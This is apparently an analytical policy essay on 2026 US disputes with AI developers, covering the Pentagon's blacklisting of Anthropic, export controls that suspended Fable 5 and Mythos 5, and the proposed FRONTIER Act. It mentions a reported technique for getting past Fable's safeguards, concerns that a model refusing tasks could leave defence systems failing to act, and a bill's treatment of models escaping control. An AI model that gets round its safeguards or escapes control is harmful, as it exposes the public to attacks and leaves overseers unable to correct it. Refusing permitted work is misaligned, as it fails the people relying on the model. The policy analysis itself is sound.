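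That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, later described the meeting to the court, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security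 and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Two days later, Amodei (2026) described the same threats in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called them contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as indispensable. The threat to use the Act was therefore real, but it was spoken and conditional. No order followed, and Lawfare concluded that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the day of the deadline.

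At 3:47 p.m., before the 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amodei said no American company had received the designation before. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

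OpenAI announced a contract for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, and its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly restated existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff, then apologised for the tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The two companies had similar worries, but Anthropic wanted limits that went further than the law.

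### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage or subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, or action to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
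| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the wider ban | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the social media posts. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, but the company gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military is running it. Michael also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin took as evidence of the real motive. She also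 noted that the government was still working with Anthropic on Mythos, which the NSA, itself part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use by April.

Judge Gregory Katsas reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

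Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

Some of the evidence that persuaded Katsas was weak. Claude had refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. His underlying worry is more convincing, because a buyer cannot tell from a model's weights what it will refuse. But this applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

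On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction protects Anthropic's other business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government only had to win once to create risks for contractors that use Claude.

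### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. By his account, an officer might have had to wait mid-operation for a company's permission. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*), but it objects to letting a supplier make the final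 decision.

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. A manufacturer often knows better than its customers how its product fails, and few people would object if an aircraft maker refused to approve a manoeuvre that might tear off the wings. Amodei also argued that surveillance law is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

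The reliability argument is the better one for a company to make, because it concerns the product. The surveillance argument is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a weaker reason for a supplier to set policy itself. Still, a company can decline a sale even if its reasons are wrong. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch, and Hegseth said he had many options. An ordinary contract dispute would have ended there. Barring every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic went far beyond protecting the Pentagon's own systems.

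### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Act dates from 1950, when defence production mostly meant steel, ships and aircraft. It lets the president impose contracts, put government orders ahead of all others, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government can also use the Act to lend money to suppliers and to demand information, a power President Biden used for AI in 2023.

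How much this would have helped Hegseth depends on what he ordered:

- **The existing model without the two limits.** This was his best case. The limits were only terms in a contract, since Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with Claude. But the Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of them.
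- **A retrained model that refuses less.** The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. A former employee of a frontier lab, jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, doubts that officials could even specify such a model, because nobody fully understands how training a model to behave well affects its other abilities. A developer could also argue that the order forces it to express views it does not hold.
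- **The weights.** The Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The government could still try to order a copy at a fair price, and a developer that sells only access could reply that weights are not something it supplies.

The ventilator orders of 2020 do not settle these questions. Trump used the Act to order General Motors to produce ventilators, which it had not made before, but the company had already agreed to make them and did not challenge the order in court.

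Compulsion would cost the government little at first, but it could not stop staff from leaving. The Act excludes employment contracts, and California law lets researchers leave for a competitor. In jhallard's thought experiment, a compelled retraining takes twice as long as usual, a few senior researchers resign, investors become alarmed, and the government ends up rescuing a company that is no longer at the frontier. Anthropic has done better than this scenario suggests. Investors were discussing trillion-dollar valuations for both Anthropic and OpenAI in June, although by then Lin had blocked much of the punishment.

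The Act also leaves plenty of room for political abuse, because the president decides which orders national defence requires. But officials who want to pressure a developer may have faster tools. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how, in June, an export order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours.

### Seizing a company, and paying for it

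In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, often called the Steel Seizure case. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a similar power for labour disputes.

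Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. A president who seized an AI lab by order alone would fall into the second or third category, especially now that the requisition power has lapsed. jhallard assumes that a sufficiently determined government would change the law, which it could do only with votes in both houses of Congress.

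Even then the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation", which normally means market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so a developer would have a strong claim to payment for its weights and training methods. As a share of the economy, buying one lab at a valuation of $1 trillion would cost about ten times as much as a peak year of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

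Temporary control is cheaper, and the United States used it in the First World War. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railways under a 1916 law. Wartime traffic had jammed the lines to the eastern ports, and the government ran the competing companies as one system. The owners kept their shares and received a yearly payment based on their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government returned the railways in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion because costs rose faster than fares and freight rates. It also ran the telephone network for a year from August 1918.

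Most railway and telephone workers stayed, because their jobs hadn't changed and they had few other places to do the same work. But in April 1919, telephone operators in New England went on strike for higher pay and cut off much of the region's service for several days, until the government gave in.

Temporary federal control would be harder to apply to an AI lab than to a railway. A locomotive built in 1917 could still pull trains in 1920, but a frontier model falls behind within months, and building the next one depends on researchers who can leave. After two years of federal control, the owners might get back the buildings and chips without the people who had made the company valuable. Datacentres are much more like railways, so temporary control would suit them better.

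The telephone takeover also shows how political abuse could arise. Wilson put the network under his postmaster general, Albert Burleson, who was then keeping socialist and anti-war publications out of the mail. An official in charge of a chatbot that millions consult would have a similar opportunity to suppress criticism.

### A public stake

A government can buy shares in a company instead of forcing a takeover. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, so the company was negotiating under pressure.

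In early June 2026, Trump expressed interest in government stakes in the leading AI labs, according to The Cairo Review. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, which Kalash thinks could give the company political protection against tougher regulation. At a $1 trillion valuation, that stake would be worth $50 billion, but taxpayers would pay nothing up front because it would be a gift. Researchers would also have little reason to resign if the government held shares without interfering in their work.

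The danger of political abuse is greater. A government that profits from a company may be lenient with it, and officials could use their votes to influence what its models say. Kalash argues that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without firm separation between those roles. He would put the shares in an independent fund, cap or suspend the fund's votes, and keep the company fully subject to competition and liability law. A stake on those terms would give the public a share of the profits, but it would not have helped Hegseth change Claude's limits.

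### Turning failed labs into public ones

Schneier and his co-author, the data scientist Nathan Sanders, would support full public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if the companies fail in the markets. They argue that the companies could fail because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free alternatives that are nearly as good. Congress would then turn the companies' research operations into national laboratories, and local or regional public utilities would run the computing. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

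Waiting for a collapse would make the purchase much cheaper, because shares in a failed company are worth little. The state would still have to pay for each new training run, and might inherit contracts for computing power that jhallard puts at billions or tens of billions of dollars per lab. Some of those contracts could be cancelled or renegotiated in bankruptcy.

Pay is a bigger problem. Schneier and Sanders want salaries in line with the civil service, whose general pay scale stops at about $200,000, and say that anyone dissatisfied can leave. Meta has offered top researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars. If the whole industry collapsed, few companies could still make such offers, but if only OpenAI and Anthropic failed, Google could hire their best people. Aschenbrenner's contractor model would reduce the problem, and contractors already run most of the Energy Department's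 national laboratories.

Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to oversee the labs more rigorously than venture capitalists do, and want the labs' models to reflect democratic values. But the Pentagon dispute became public because a private company could refuse, publish its reasons and sue. The director of a government laboratory who refused the same request might lose their job. Before taking over a lab, Congress would need to protect its director from political dismissal and write any limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law.

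## The order that took Fable and Mythos offline

Anthropic had already lost some customers because the Pentagon blacklisted it. On 12 June 2026, within a few hours of a letter from the Commerce Department, it lost every customer for its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on export law, which in AI it had used mainly to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China. This time it applied the law to models that people around the world use but that stay on their developer's servers.

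### From Mythos to a voluntary review

Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access only to 11 large partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

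The White House then drafted an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of the companies' leaders. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

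The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a limit of 30 days. Most of Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to strengthen their own defences against hacking. Section 3 sets out the review:

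1. Officials develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

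The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But that provision does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and the order's last section denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so Anthropic could not have relied on it ten days later.

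Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had called the order a step in the right direction but worried about how much it left to the NSA's director. He had already warned that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

### Nineteen days without Fable

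On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for the general public, has filters that block most hacking-related requests. Mythos has fewer filters, and only vetted partners could use it. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters quoted a person close to the company as saying that officials had tested Fable and approved its release.

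The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central demand, that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not describe the security problem in detail. By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

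Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos but not those on Fable. He could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

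| | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | Vetted partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved American organisations, with other partners to follow |

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return for having the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI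 models* (2026).

### What the law allowed

Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter, like the one that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes before it publishes a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that Lutnick's letter had no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

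The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

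Both grounds have a weakness. Section 744.22 concerns a list of countries, but the letter covered the whole world. The government could correctly answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through almost any country, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the section so broadly. The 2018 law requires an interagency and public notice process before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

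The letter also covered deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is a foreign person for this purpose, while a Canadian with permanent residence is not.

A rule about foreigners shut out Americans too because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell them apart. People sign up for an AI service with an email address, and the company has no reason to ask for a passport. Location doesn't establish nationality, because foreigners live in the United States, Americans live abroad, and anyone can disguise where they are. A business customer may also have staff of many nationalities using one account. Even if Anthropic had guessed nationality with 99% accuracy, it would have been wrong about a million people in every 100 million.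 Criminal penalties under the 2018 law apply only to wilful violations, but the government can impose civil fines for honest mistakes.

The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, calls compliance "completely impossible". Anthropic says, more narrowly, that it could not check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. Much of the disruption came from the lack of notice. Banks verify their customers' identities, and with a few months' notice an AI company could presumably do the same for large accounts.

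### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, only the answer has to cross the border, and the user never receives the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website at the end of June. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, also implies that Commerce lacked the power to control remote access.

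The deemed export rule has a similar difficulty, because it applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, since nobody has yet revealed anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that, on that reading, a foreigner who types a question into Fable has not received the technology behind it.

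The essay predicts that the government will point to distillation. If a rival can reproduce part of a model's ability by training on its answers, then selling those answers might amount to releasing the model. The essay rebuts this by comparing the answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

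This comparison helps Anthropic less than it first appears, because reverse engineering a large program is slow, whereas the NSA says Chinese companies already distil American models in bulk. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so it might justify limits on heavy users or on Chinese companies, but hardly a ban on individual Canadians who use the models lightly. Moreover, Lutnick said he feared that foreign intelligence services would use the models, which is different from copying them.

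Rozenshtein suggests a theory that fits this fear better. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. An answer that helped someone build such a tool could therefore itself count as controlled technology. That might support an order to block dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. A control on the weights would have a stronger legal basis, but ordinary users never receive the weights, so it would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people who would have to fix the safeguards.

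Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order on 23 June. It was building Fable into its product when its developers in Canada lost access, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company argued that no existing control covers a model hosted in the cloud and that the order went beyond the 2018 law. It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", a category, including books and films, that Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

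The company dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records. No judge ruled on Commerce's reading of the law, so Commerce can use it again. Future challengers will face the same problem, since a 19-day order may end before a court rules. The 2018 law also exempts export decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

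### The case for acting within hours

According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had demonstrated the bypass, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable. Sacks said Anthropic refused, and that the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. He described the danger as comparable to that of a working cyberweapon.

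If that was right, there was a good reason not to wait, because a published proposal with a comment period would have told attackers what to look for and given them time to use it. BIS had made a similar argument about stockpiling in 2022. Acting on a false alarm is also a less serious mistake than failing to prevent a real attack, because a company can put a model back online, as Anthropic did, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital. Adam Conner, a strong critic of the administration, accepts in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that the executive may need a temporary power of this kind.

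But the evidence for an emergency was thin. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce Fable's results from Amazon's report. Anthropic had a strong interest in that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. If they were right, the order took very little away from attackers while depriving defenders of Mythos.

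Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the new filter and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders cannot easily check either account.

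The dispute with the Pentagon made the order look like revenge, especially after Hegseth publicly celebrated it. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later shows that officials were worried about more than one company, so revenge is less likely to be the whole explanation. Still, the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution but only made a request to OpenAI.

The need for speed can justify a short order based on incomplete evidence, but it does not explain why this order had no end date or why Lutnick included Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted.

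### How allies reacted

The order applied to allies as well as adversaries. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its staff now needed a licence as foreign persons. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos were all American.

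Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed AI of its own. The Solicitors Journal, a British legal magazine, expected Brussels to see the shutdown as vindication of its existing plans for European AI. At the G7 summit in France, leaders discussed a scheme that would give trusted countries access to the most capable models. The scheme would suit the members, but Chatham House warned it would increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

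The order also undercut the Trump administration's own programme, running since July 2025, to sell packages of American chips, software and models to friendly countries. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, said the government's willingness to remove the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that officials no longer cared about the export strategy. A lobbyist in the same article thought the order might be a one-off. The White House defended the order as a balance between innovation and national security.

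### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI complied on 26 June, releasing the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, who had planned an open launch, called this "bad news". CAISI ran more tests, the company met officials again, and the administration gave its approval on 7 July, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. OpenAI said this kind of vetting should not become the long-term default,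 according to Quartz (2026).

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design a regular process. They reportedly finished it in early August, and the White House decided to keep it secret. The process relies on voluntary cooperation and excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That is a serious omission, because a letter like the one Lutnick used to take Fable offline could not recall an open model as quickly. But an American review could do little about Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

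De Mooy (2026) accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that governments have good reason to review such models before release. By her count, about 100 organisations had early access, but outsiders did not know how officials chose them. They also did not know which abilities bring a model under review, when the 30 days start, what happens when they run out, or how a developer can appeal. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

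Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. De Mooy responds that export law has long combined public limits with secret methods. A company in the 1990s knew that a 40-bit key was exportable, and Nvidia can calculate whether a new chip needs a licence before building it. AI developers have no such figure, and training compute would be a poor substitute, for the same reasons that weaken other compute thresholds. But the government could at least name the kinds of ability that lead to a review and publish how many models it has examined and for how long.

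### Licensing in practice

Within days of the June letter, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that the United States now had a licensing regime for frontier AI and did not want to admit it. The R Street Institute, on the right, and Conner, on the left, agree. The White House has always described its process as voluntary.

From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to offer Fable to a foreigner. GPT-5.6 is a harder case, because no law stopped OpenAI from launching it, but the company had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight. In July, Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A request backed by that threat works much like a licence requirement as long as companies believe the threat, and their behaviour suggests that they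 do. Even after Lutnick had withdrawn the controls, Anthropic continued to consult officials about which other partners could have Mythos. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which also suggests that companies believe the threat.

So the critics' description is right for the leading American developers and their most capable models, but not for the rest of the industry, since open models are exempt and weaker ones apparently face no review. The system governs release, not training, so it does not stop a company from building a more dangerous model and using it internally.

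Developers have fewer protections than they would under an ordinary licensing system. A drug company can read the standard it has to meet, and if the regulator withdraws approval, the company gets reasons and can appeal. Anthropic had let the government test Fable and, if Reuters' source is right, the government had approved it. Three days after launch, Anthropic lost the right to offer the model to foreigners, without a detailed explanation. Conner adds that a president could use the same discretion to favour a company in which his family had invested, or to demand changes to what a model says about politics. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but it would be hard to find out because the framework is secret.

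The letter came 66 days after Mythos was announced, which supports the prediction that officials act within months once they judge a capability dangerous. It is less clear whether they had a lawful way to act.

Anthropic objected to how the government used its power, but not to the government having such power. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, repeated its view that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had proposed that such decisions consider third-party assessments and that the law guard against political favouritism. The position is partly self-interested, because a general law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and a company worth more than $900 billion can afford to comply. It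 is also more demanding than anything in Executive Order 14409, which asks developers only for voluntary cooperation.

A law of that kind would have given Anthropic reasons for the order, a deadline and someone to appeal to. But it might not have kept Fable online on 12 June, because officials who use an emergency power have to act before anyone has established the facts.

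## Bills and pledges to govern AI developers

In July 2026, six weeks after Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would set rules for such orders. Its main sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill contains the safety rules from a 269-page draft they released on 4 June. They split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far.

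### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
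| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough |

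OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta almost certainly belong in the top tier. A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up, so a start-up could spend $3 billion on training and stay in the lowest tier if it had almost no revenue.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

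A risk framework is a company's plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, including how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. California's SB 53 requires a framework but lets each company decide how demanding to make it. The FRONTIER Act would also require one, but the under secretary would set minimum requirements. The bill would make large developers file a yearly statement of who owns them before they could develop or run a frontier model. This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill gives officials no power to refuse.

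Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation. Developers must report incidents such as loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. So OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 may not cover.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the verifier has to decide whether the framework, and everything else the company does about catastrophic risk, is adequate. The under secretary would license verifiers after checking their methods, their expertise and their independence from the AI industry. A verifier could see unredacted records and question staff. It would send a report to the company and the under secretary simultaneously at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to respond to any recommended fixes, and the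 verifier would have another seven days to judge the response.

The bill defines a catastrophe using much the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. An event counts only if the model contributed by helping someone make or use a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or by escaping control. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk of such a catastrophe.

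Taken literally, this is a lenient standard. Suppose experts expect a model to produce $50 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of it causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, but few regulators would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster from a nuclear power station.

The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient too. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. To counter this leniency, the under secretary could order extra assessments at any time, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be too dangerous. But injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

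### One dangerous model, day by day

Suppose a very large developer releases a model, and its verifier then discovers a simple trick for getting past the safeguards. With the trick, the model gives beginners help with a biological weapon that they could not find in any public source. The verifier concludes that a catastrophe could be imminent and has 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who can then act as follows:

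1. On day 0 the secretary serves a provisional order on the developer, and it takes effect at once. This requires only a preliminary judgement that the danger is imminent. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time.
2. By day 3 the secretary sends the order to Congress.
3. By day 10 the developer may ask for a hearing. The secretary can choose the official who runs it, but has to share the evidence and show that it is adequate.
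4. By day 40 at the latest, the secretary decides the case, because the bill allows 30 days from the developer's request.
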